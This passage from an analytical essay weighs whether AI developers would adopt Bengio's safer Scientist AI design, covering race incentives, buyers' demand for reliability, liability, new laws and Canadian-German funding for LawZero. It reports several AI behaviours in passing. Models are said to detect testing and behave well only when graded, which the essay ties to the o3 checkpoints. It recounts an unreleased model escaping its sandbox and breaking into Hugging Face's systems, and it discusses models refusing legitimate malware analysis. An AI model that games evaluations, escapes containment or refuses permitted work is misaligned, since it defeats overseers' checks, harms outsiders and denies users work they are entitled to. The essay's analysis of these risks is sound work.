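Developers may see little need to switch, and they don't usually say that they are trapped in a prisoner's dilemma. Wiblin's impression is that people at the companies are pretty happy with how well their current alignment techniques are working, though also scared of what is to come. If those techniques improve fast enough, a company could get most of the safety it needs without switching. A new design could also mature too late to matter. Lockwood quotes Amodei, who wrote in the January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI may be only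 one or two years from building its own successors.

People at the same companies have expressed doubts. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who believes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. That is an argument for slowing down, but a developer could accept it and still expect current methods to catch up.

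Bengio accepts that the companies' fixes might work, but he sees no strong assurance that they will. He adds that recent models detect when they are being tested, so the fixes may appear to work when they don't. The o3 checkpoints support this concern, because a model that behaves well only when it predicts that the grader will reward good behaviour would pass many of the tests companies rely on.

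Wiblin put another argument to Bengio on behalf of the people who work on current methods: fixing the industry's most reckless practices could reduce risk more than a perfect guarantee would add afterwards. If the risk of disaster is now 50% and those fixes could bring it down to 10%, a perfect guarantee could then remove only the last 10 percentage points, so it would be worth a quarter as much as the fixes.

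Bengio answered that on a logarithmic scale, reducing the risk from 10% to zero is infinitely better. That is true but doesn't answer the argument, because people's chance of survival depends on the probability itself, not its logarithm. He gave a better answer in the same conversation, saying that the world can do both and that developing an alternative would cost a fraction of what the companies spend.

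The two approaches should then be compared by how much the same additional money would reduce the risk. Suppose $100 million more for current methods would lower the risk from 10% to 9.5%. A new design that would remove the whole 10% if it worked and developers adopted it would be a better use of that money if the chance of both were above 5%. The disagreement is therefore largely about that chance, and the game gives a reason to worry that developers would not adopt the design. It is also unknown whether the fixes would bring the risk down to 10%.

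Another possible reason is the belief that a developer must stay at the frontier to have a positive influence, which Bengio attributes to OpenAI and Anthropic (Goldman 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*). Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, interprets Amodei's essay as a commitment to race because others will go ahead regardless.

Bengio calls this motivated cognition, in which people avoid thoughts that threaten their self-image, and says he did the same for years. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an open letter to researchers, he rejects the claims that America must beat China and that each company must beat the others, because none of them is prepared to build advanced AI safely. He quotes Jacob Coxon, who had recently left Anthropic, as saying of its staff that "people have accepted that the whole race is happening".

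Motivated cognition may well explain why the argument for staying in the race is so popular, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. In the two-developer game, a careful company that drops out leaves the prize to its rival. The argument is weaker as a defence of current training methods, because a company can stay at the frontier and still put a few per cent of its researchers on an alternative.

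### Would a company that is behind take the gamble?

Wiblin suggested that a company doing badly with current training methods might be easier to convince to switch. A leading company will fall behind if it bets on a new design and fails, while one that is already far behind has less to lose and might leap ahead. Bengio called this plausible, but neither named a company that might do it.

Whether switching to a new design makes sense depends on a developer's chance of winning the market without it. Suppose, for illustration, that the design has a 15% chance of working. A developer that adopts it has an 80% chance of winning if it works and no chance if it fails, which gives a 12% chance overall. Switching then makes sense for a company that would otherwise have a 10% chance of winning, but not for a leader with a 60% chance.

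But this assumes the new design is much more capable than the old one. If success only made the lagging company the leader's equal, with a 50% chance of winning, the gamble would give it a 7.5% chance overall, and it should refuse too. Bengio expects Scientist AI to be more capable, but that is one of his least tested claims.

Safety is an even weaker reason to switch for a company that is behind. In the version of the game without a capability loss, a company that switches alone cuts the risk of disaster from 20% to 10%. That reduction is worth 5 to a company with a 50% chance of winning, but only 1 to a company with a 10% chance, because it is unlikely to win the prize that a disaster would destroy.

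Theory and experiment also suggest that companies take less care when they are behind. In Fudenberg and Koh's account of restraint between two unequal firms, only the leader holds back, and the follower races until it catches up. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a similar situation on 338 people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Pairs of players repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised the player's risk of a setback if they finished first or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

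The researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, and that cautious people would play more safely. The data supported neither prediction. They then looked for other patterns and found that players chose unsafe development more often after their opponent had done so, and more often when they were behind.

The effect of the opponent's last move was consistent. The effect of being behind was statistically significant in one of the two fullest versions of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113), so a new experiment is needed to confirm it. The risk fell only on the player who took it, as in an earlier race model, *To regulate or not* (2019), whereas an AI disaster could hit everyone. The safe option was also always the slower one, so the experiment can't show what players would do if the safe option gave them a chance to leap ahead.

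A lagging company can also take the simpler option of copying the leader. Current training methods are known to work, and falling computing costs make it cheaper each year to match the leader's present capabilities. Copying rarely wins the market, but it lets the company keep customers and investors while it competes.

A new company has no such position to protect, so it may be a better candidate than a lagging one. LeCun's AMI Labs is an example, though investors backed it mainly for the new capability he promised.

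## Customers, laws and public money

A developer might switch to a safer design if outsiders changed its incentives. Customers could pay extra for reliability, lawmakers could make unsafe systems more expensive to sell, and governments could fund the first full-scale trial.

### Who would pay for reliability?

Wiblin asked Bengio whether Scientist AI could find buyers even if it were less capable than its rivals. Wiblin suggested armies and banks, since many businesses are wary of using today's agents where a mistake could be disastrous. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that early versions would probably go to such customers, and that reliability will become a crucial selling point as agents spread. Be Giant says hospitals, laboratories and small businesses could also benefit.

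A bank might want a different product from an advertising agency. In an invented example, a current agent saves its user $5 per task and makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 tasks. A guardrail catches nine in ten of those mistakes but costs 70 cents per task in computing and false alarms. A new, safer agent makes as few serious mistakes as the guarded one but is less capable, so it saves only $4 per task.

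| Cost of a serious mistake | Current agent | Current agent with guardrail | Safer, less capable agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $4.90 | $4.29 | $3.99 |
| $10,000 | $4.00 | $4.20 | $3.90 |
| $100,000 | −$5.00 | $3.30 | $3.00 |
| $1,000,000 | −$95.00 | −$5.70 | −$6.00 |

The amounts are the average gain per task. The agency's worst mistake is an embarrassing email, so it should buy only the current agent. The guardrail is worth its price once a mistake costs more than about $8,000. When a mistake costs more than $50,000, the current agent loses money, so the bank's main alternative to the guardrail is its own staff, and another AI's lower price matters little. When a mistake costs more than $430,000, the bank shouldn't use any of the AI options.

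A market like this is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Neither Bengio nor Wiblin buys AI for a bank or an army, and they cited no survey, tender or sale. LawZero can't provide sales figures either, because it doesn't plan to show its first working products until 2027.

The bank would also have to know how often each agent fails. If it ran an agent alongside its staff on 300,000 tasks and found no serious mistakes, it could be 95% confident that the rate of such mistakes was below one in 100,000. A large bank could run that test on ordinary payments, but it would miss an agent that deceives its managers only in rare situations. An army would find testing even harder, because the situations it cares about most rarely arise in peacetime. An army also sometimes intends to do harm, so an ordinary definition of harm would make the guardrail useless to it.

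### The guardrail as a first product

In the table, the guardrail beats the safer agent because it keeps the current agent's abilities. Bengio expects companies to adopt the guardrail first because developers can add it to the monitors they already run.

A developer could buy the guardrail to run inside its own service, or a bank could buy it to put between somebody else's agent and the bank's accounts. The second use fits the aim, described in Be Giant, of giving control to the people who use and deploy AI and taking some away from the few companies that build it. The bank could buy protection without waiting for any developer to change its mind.

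The safety theorem probably won't cover the first version of the guardrail, so LawZero would have to sell it on test results. Rivals can make guardrails out of ordinary language models too, and a customer who sees only test results may not be able to tell an honest guardrail from one that is merely accurate on the tests. Sales would do little to change how frontier models are trained. They might help developers sell more agents trained the current way, because banks that now refuse to use those agents could start.

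### When a refusal does the damage

Some customers already complain that AI systems are too cautious. Bianco (2026) makes this complaint in *The safety penalty*, written for Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the network company Cisco. The penalty he describes is the time that security teams lose when a model refuses legitimate work, such as taking apart malware, because the request looks harmful.

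Bianco's main example is from July 2026. Testers had removed the guardrails from an unreleased OpenAI model, which escaped its sandbox and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, but the model refused. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with fewer restrictions, but this delayed its response. Bianco points out that most organisations couldn't have switched so quickly, and that attackers can pick a model that doesn't refuse them.

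This evidence consists of one incident and an argument, with no figures on how often models refuse. Bianco also accepts that guardrails make sense in ordinary business and may be welcome for keeping agents in check. Still, the evidence is a serious problem for the idea that high-stakes customers will pay for caution. Armies, like security teams, face opponents who won't slow down to match them. And if open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, as Bianco says they have, an annoyed customer can switch to one.

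Bengio's guardrail should do better than a filter that reacts to alarming words, because it compares the risk of acting with the risk of doing nothing. Analysing malware already on the victim's server adds little danger compared with the large risk of delay. But the guardrail also rejects requests when its risk estimates are uncertain, and unfamiliar requests are most likely in an emergency. A guardrail that withholds 1% of answers on an ordinary day might withhold 10% during an attack.

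Bianco proposes that customers have the final say over what their AI may do, and keep a fallback model ready. A bank that owned its guardrail could choose its own thresholds, which would address his complaint. But it could also set them so high that the guardrail never blocked anything, and that might harm other people. An OpenAI model that someone else was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Hugging Face could not have protected itself by choosing its own suppliers more carefully. Protecting outsiders like this is usually a job for the law.

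### What the new laws require

Four recent laws cover the developers of the most capable models, and the European one also covers particular uses of AI.

| Law | Dates | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours |
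| Illinois, SB 315 | From the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits |
| EU AI Act, powerful general-purpose models | Since August 2025 | Testing, measures against systemic risks, reports of serious incidents |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Risk management, human oversight, accuracy and robustness |

None of them specifies how a developer should train a model or sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. American nuclear regulators, by comparison, use a target of no more than one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of running a reactor.

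SB 53 contains half of such a rule. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Someone could use that definition almost word for word as a question for a Predictor. But the law lets the developer choose its own thresholds and describe its own precautions, so a company that relies on refusal training and monitors can comply by explaining how it uses them.

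The penalties are also small. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and fines them up to $1 million for a first violation. That is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, far less than the cost of retraining a frontier model.

These laws could make safety easier to observe. Incident reports would show customers which systems had failed, though only after the failure. Illinois goes furthest. Its law is the first in any American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). How much the audits help depends on what the auditors check. A company with a weak framework will pass if they check only whether it followed that framework. But if auditors judge the evidence itself, as METR did when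 it found Anthropic's case well short of ruling out misalignment, a developer with a stronger safety argument could prove it to buyers.

The EU AI Act comes closest to regulating design. For high-risk uses, it requires providers to reduce risks through design and development as far as is technically feasible, and to build systems that people can effectively oversee. The "technically feasible" standard could become more demanding if somebody demonstrated a safer design. But these requirements apply to the finished system, so a provider could probably meet them by adding a good guardrail to a conventional model.

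The Act also treats the suggested customers very differently. It exempts systems used only for military purposes, but banks that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness come under its high-risk rules in December 2027, and AI in medical devices follows in August 2028. An amendment in force since July postponed both deadlines, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). If LawZero keeps to its plan, it could offer banks a guardrail shortly before they have to comply.

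Bengio thinks the laws are weak partly because there is no safe alternative. Governments hesitate to impose safety barriers that might hold back their own companies, and they could be firmer if somebody had shown that a capable system can also be safe. They could then require developers to satisfy independent scientists that a system is safe before releasing it. A law that required this today would block every release or, more likely, lead developers to submit safety figures that nobody could defend.

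### How liability could change the calculation

Bengio also mentions liability, the duty to compensate people for harm. It could make investment in safety profitable even in the short term, he says. For a developer, the expected saving from a safer design is

reduction in risk × chance of having to pay × the smaller of the damage and what the company can pay

In the two-developer game, a developer that switched alone gave up 13 and cut the risk of disaster by 10 percentage points. Suppose courts would make it pay for a disaster half the time, and it could pay at most 200 before going bankrupt. If a disaster did damage of 100, switching would reduce its expected liability by 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5. The reduction would be 10 for damage of 200, and still 10 for damage of 10,000, because the company can't pay more than it has. That is less than the 13 it gives up, so liability alone wouldn't persuade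 it to switch. For switching to break even, courts would have to make it pay at least 65% of the time, or the law would have to make it carry enough insurance to raise the most it could pay from 200 to 260.

Liability therefore works best for harms that a company can pay for without going bankrupt, such as a break-in at one business or a wrong dose in one hospital. It is weakest for the catastrophes that worry Bengio most, because nobody could sue after a disaster that killed everyone.

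In many American states, somebody who claims that a product's design was defective has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, though courts are still working out when software counts as a product. A developer can currently reply that nobody has built a capable agent any other way. A public test in which Scientist AI matched a conventional agent would undermine that reply for every developer, including those not involved in the test. Developers with a lot to lose in court therefore have a reason not to run the test, even though everyone else has a reason to want it run.

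The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will soon make it easier for European claimants to seek compensation for damage caused by defective software, including AI. It covers software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that its maker was negligent.

Insurance could turn a rare, enormous bill into a yearly cost that managers notice. For $500 million of cover, a 1% annual chance of a full claim costs the insurer an average of $5 million a year, and a 0.1% chance costs $500,000. A developer that could prove it had the lower risk might save up to $4.5 million a year. But insurers would need a way to distinguish the two risks, and they have few past claims to learn from. They also rely on customers' losses being mostly independent. If 1,000 businesses use the same model and each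 has a 1% annual chance of a loss, an insurer can expect about ten claims in a typical year when the failures are independent. If one flaw in the model causes all the failures, the insurer may instead get 1,000 claims in one year out of 100 and none in the rest.

Higher liability would make developers pay for more of the harm they do to outsiders. It wouldn't provide money to test an unproven design, and a company that had to cut its risk quickly would probably add monitors to its existing system.

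### Canada and Germany back LawZero

Public money can pay for the trial directly. In February 2026, Canada and Germany signed a declaration on AI that named safe-by-design research such as LawZero's as a possible area of cooperation (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). The same month, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that Ottawa had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer" of LawZero and that the lab wanted to grow to more than 200 staff (Hemmadi, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*, 2026).

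The commitment, for up to C$300 million, came on 16 September at the ALL IN conference in Montreal (LawZero, 2026). Riehl (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that the money will pay for a larger international research team, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing in Canada, which LawZero will set up with the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C. Fortin (2026) adds in *ALL IN 2026* that only part of the computing infrastructure will be in Canada. His report doesn't give the funding's timetable, its conditions or the split between the two governments. It would be especially useful to know whether payments depend on results, such as publishing the planned comparison with a conventional model.

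The new commitment is large for safety research. It is about six times what LawZero had raised by August 2025, which was a little over US$35 million according to *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025). A British and Canadian programme for alignment research offered researchers grants of up to C$1.8 million (Government of Canada, 2025). But Canada alone had already promised C$240 million for computing capacity to Cohere, a commercial developer of language models (*Deputy Prime Minister announces $240 million for Cohere*, Government of Canada, 2024).

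The commitment is small beside the frontier companies' budgets. At this year's rate, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spend that much on capital projects in about two and a half hours. If LawZero hired 200 people at an assumed US$250,000 each a year, salaries would use up the commitment in a little over four years and leave nothing for computing.

However, the money is enough for the next important experiments. If LawZero spent US$100 million of it on computing, at $3 per H100-hour, it could pay for more than 1,600 training runs like those in the experiment on text about well-behaved AI. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that hundreds of millions of dollars would be enough for a proof of concept, which he hopes will persuade others to pay the billions needed for a full-scale model. The commitment therefore covers a first trial, which no developer seemed willing to fund alone, but not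 a product that could compete with the best agents.

Government funding also changes who LawZero depends on. LawZero says it chose to be a non-profit to insulate itself from market and government pressures. If both governments pay in full, they will have provided more than four-fifths of its known funding. Solomon stressed Canada's own AI capacity as well as safety in a statement about the funding. Those aims are compatible for now, but they could conflict if, say, LawZero's best option were to give its method to an American company.

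### A coalition of countries

Bengio would like governments to go much further and fund the most advanced AI systems themselves, working with companies but keeping the final decisions. He imagines perhaps ten governments, starting with democracies. They would sign a treaty, with verification, and promise to:

- develop advanced AI only in ways that are strongly assured to be safe
- never use it to dominate other countries economically, politically or militarily
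- share the benefits

The economic argument for a coalition is that safety is a public good. Suppose a full-scale Scientist AI costs $5 billion and is worth $2 billion to each of ten countries, allowing for the chance that it fails. No country would pay for it alone, but together they would get $20 billion of value for $5 billion. Each would still rather let the other nine pay, which is why Bengio wants a treaty rather than voluntary contributions.

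Wiblin doubted that Canada, Britain, the EU and Australia could beat the three leading companies by building the same kind of AI, but thought they might have a chance with a design those companies weren't trying. Bengio agreed. He quoted Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, who says that countries are either at the table or on the menu, and added that a safer technology would give these countries something to bargain with.

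The largest training runs keep growing, so even a coalition of ten governments that paid $5 billion once would have a competitive model for perhaps a year. To stay competitive, it would have to keep paying, through elections and budget cuts, for as long as the companies kept improving their models.

The coalition would also have to move quickly. Two friendly governments took seven months to go from a letter of intent to a commitment for one non-profit. Ten governments negotiating a treaty with verification would surely take longer, and the agent they would be paying for is years away. If Amodei is right that AI may soon build its own successors, the coalition could finish its first model after the competition was already decided.

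Wiblin also worried that 10 or 20 governments could work together to oppress the rest of the world, that one of them could seize control of the project, or that their leaders could use it against their own citizens. He added that a company, unlike a government, does not yet have an army. Bengio replied that a clear contract between democracies would help, and that a group can outvote one bad member.

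Voting protects the group only while no member can take the system and leave. If the model runs in one country, that country's government could seize the data centre, and if every member keeps a copy, any of the ten could remove the guardrail. Bengio now considers a dictatorship built with AI more likely than accidental loss of control, and his safety theorem doesn't cover deliberate misuse. For a coalition to be worth building, it would first need strong physical and technical controls on the model, which he has not yet described. This objection doesn't apply to the C$300 million, which pays for research on a much smaller scale.

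The companies might also be too busy to take in the result. Bengio proposes producing evidence that is hard to overlook and helping the public understand the risks, so that voters put pressure on companies and governments. The coalition's members could act more directly by refusing to let companies sell agents in their countries without safety evidence as strong as the public system's. Few developers could afford to lose their combined market. The members would first have to accept that their own businesses might get the most capable agents later than American or Chinese businesses.
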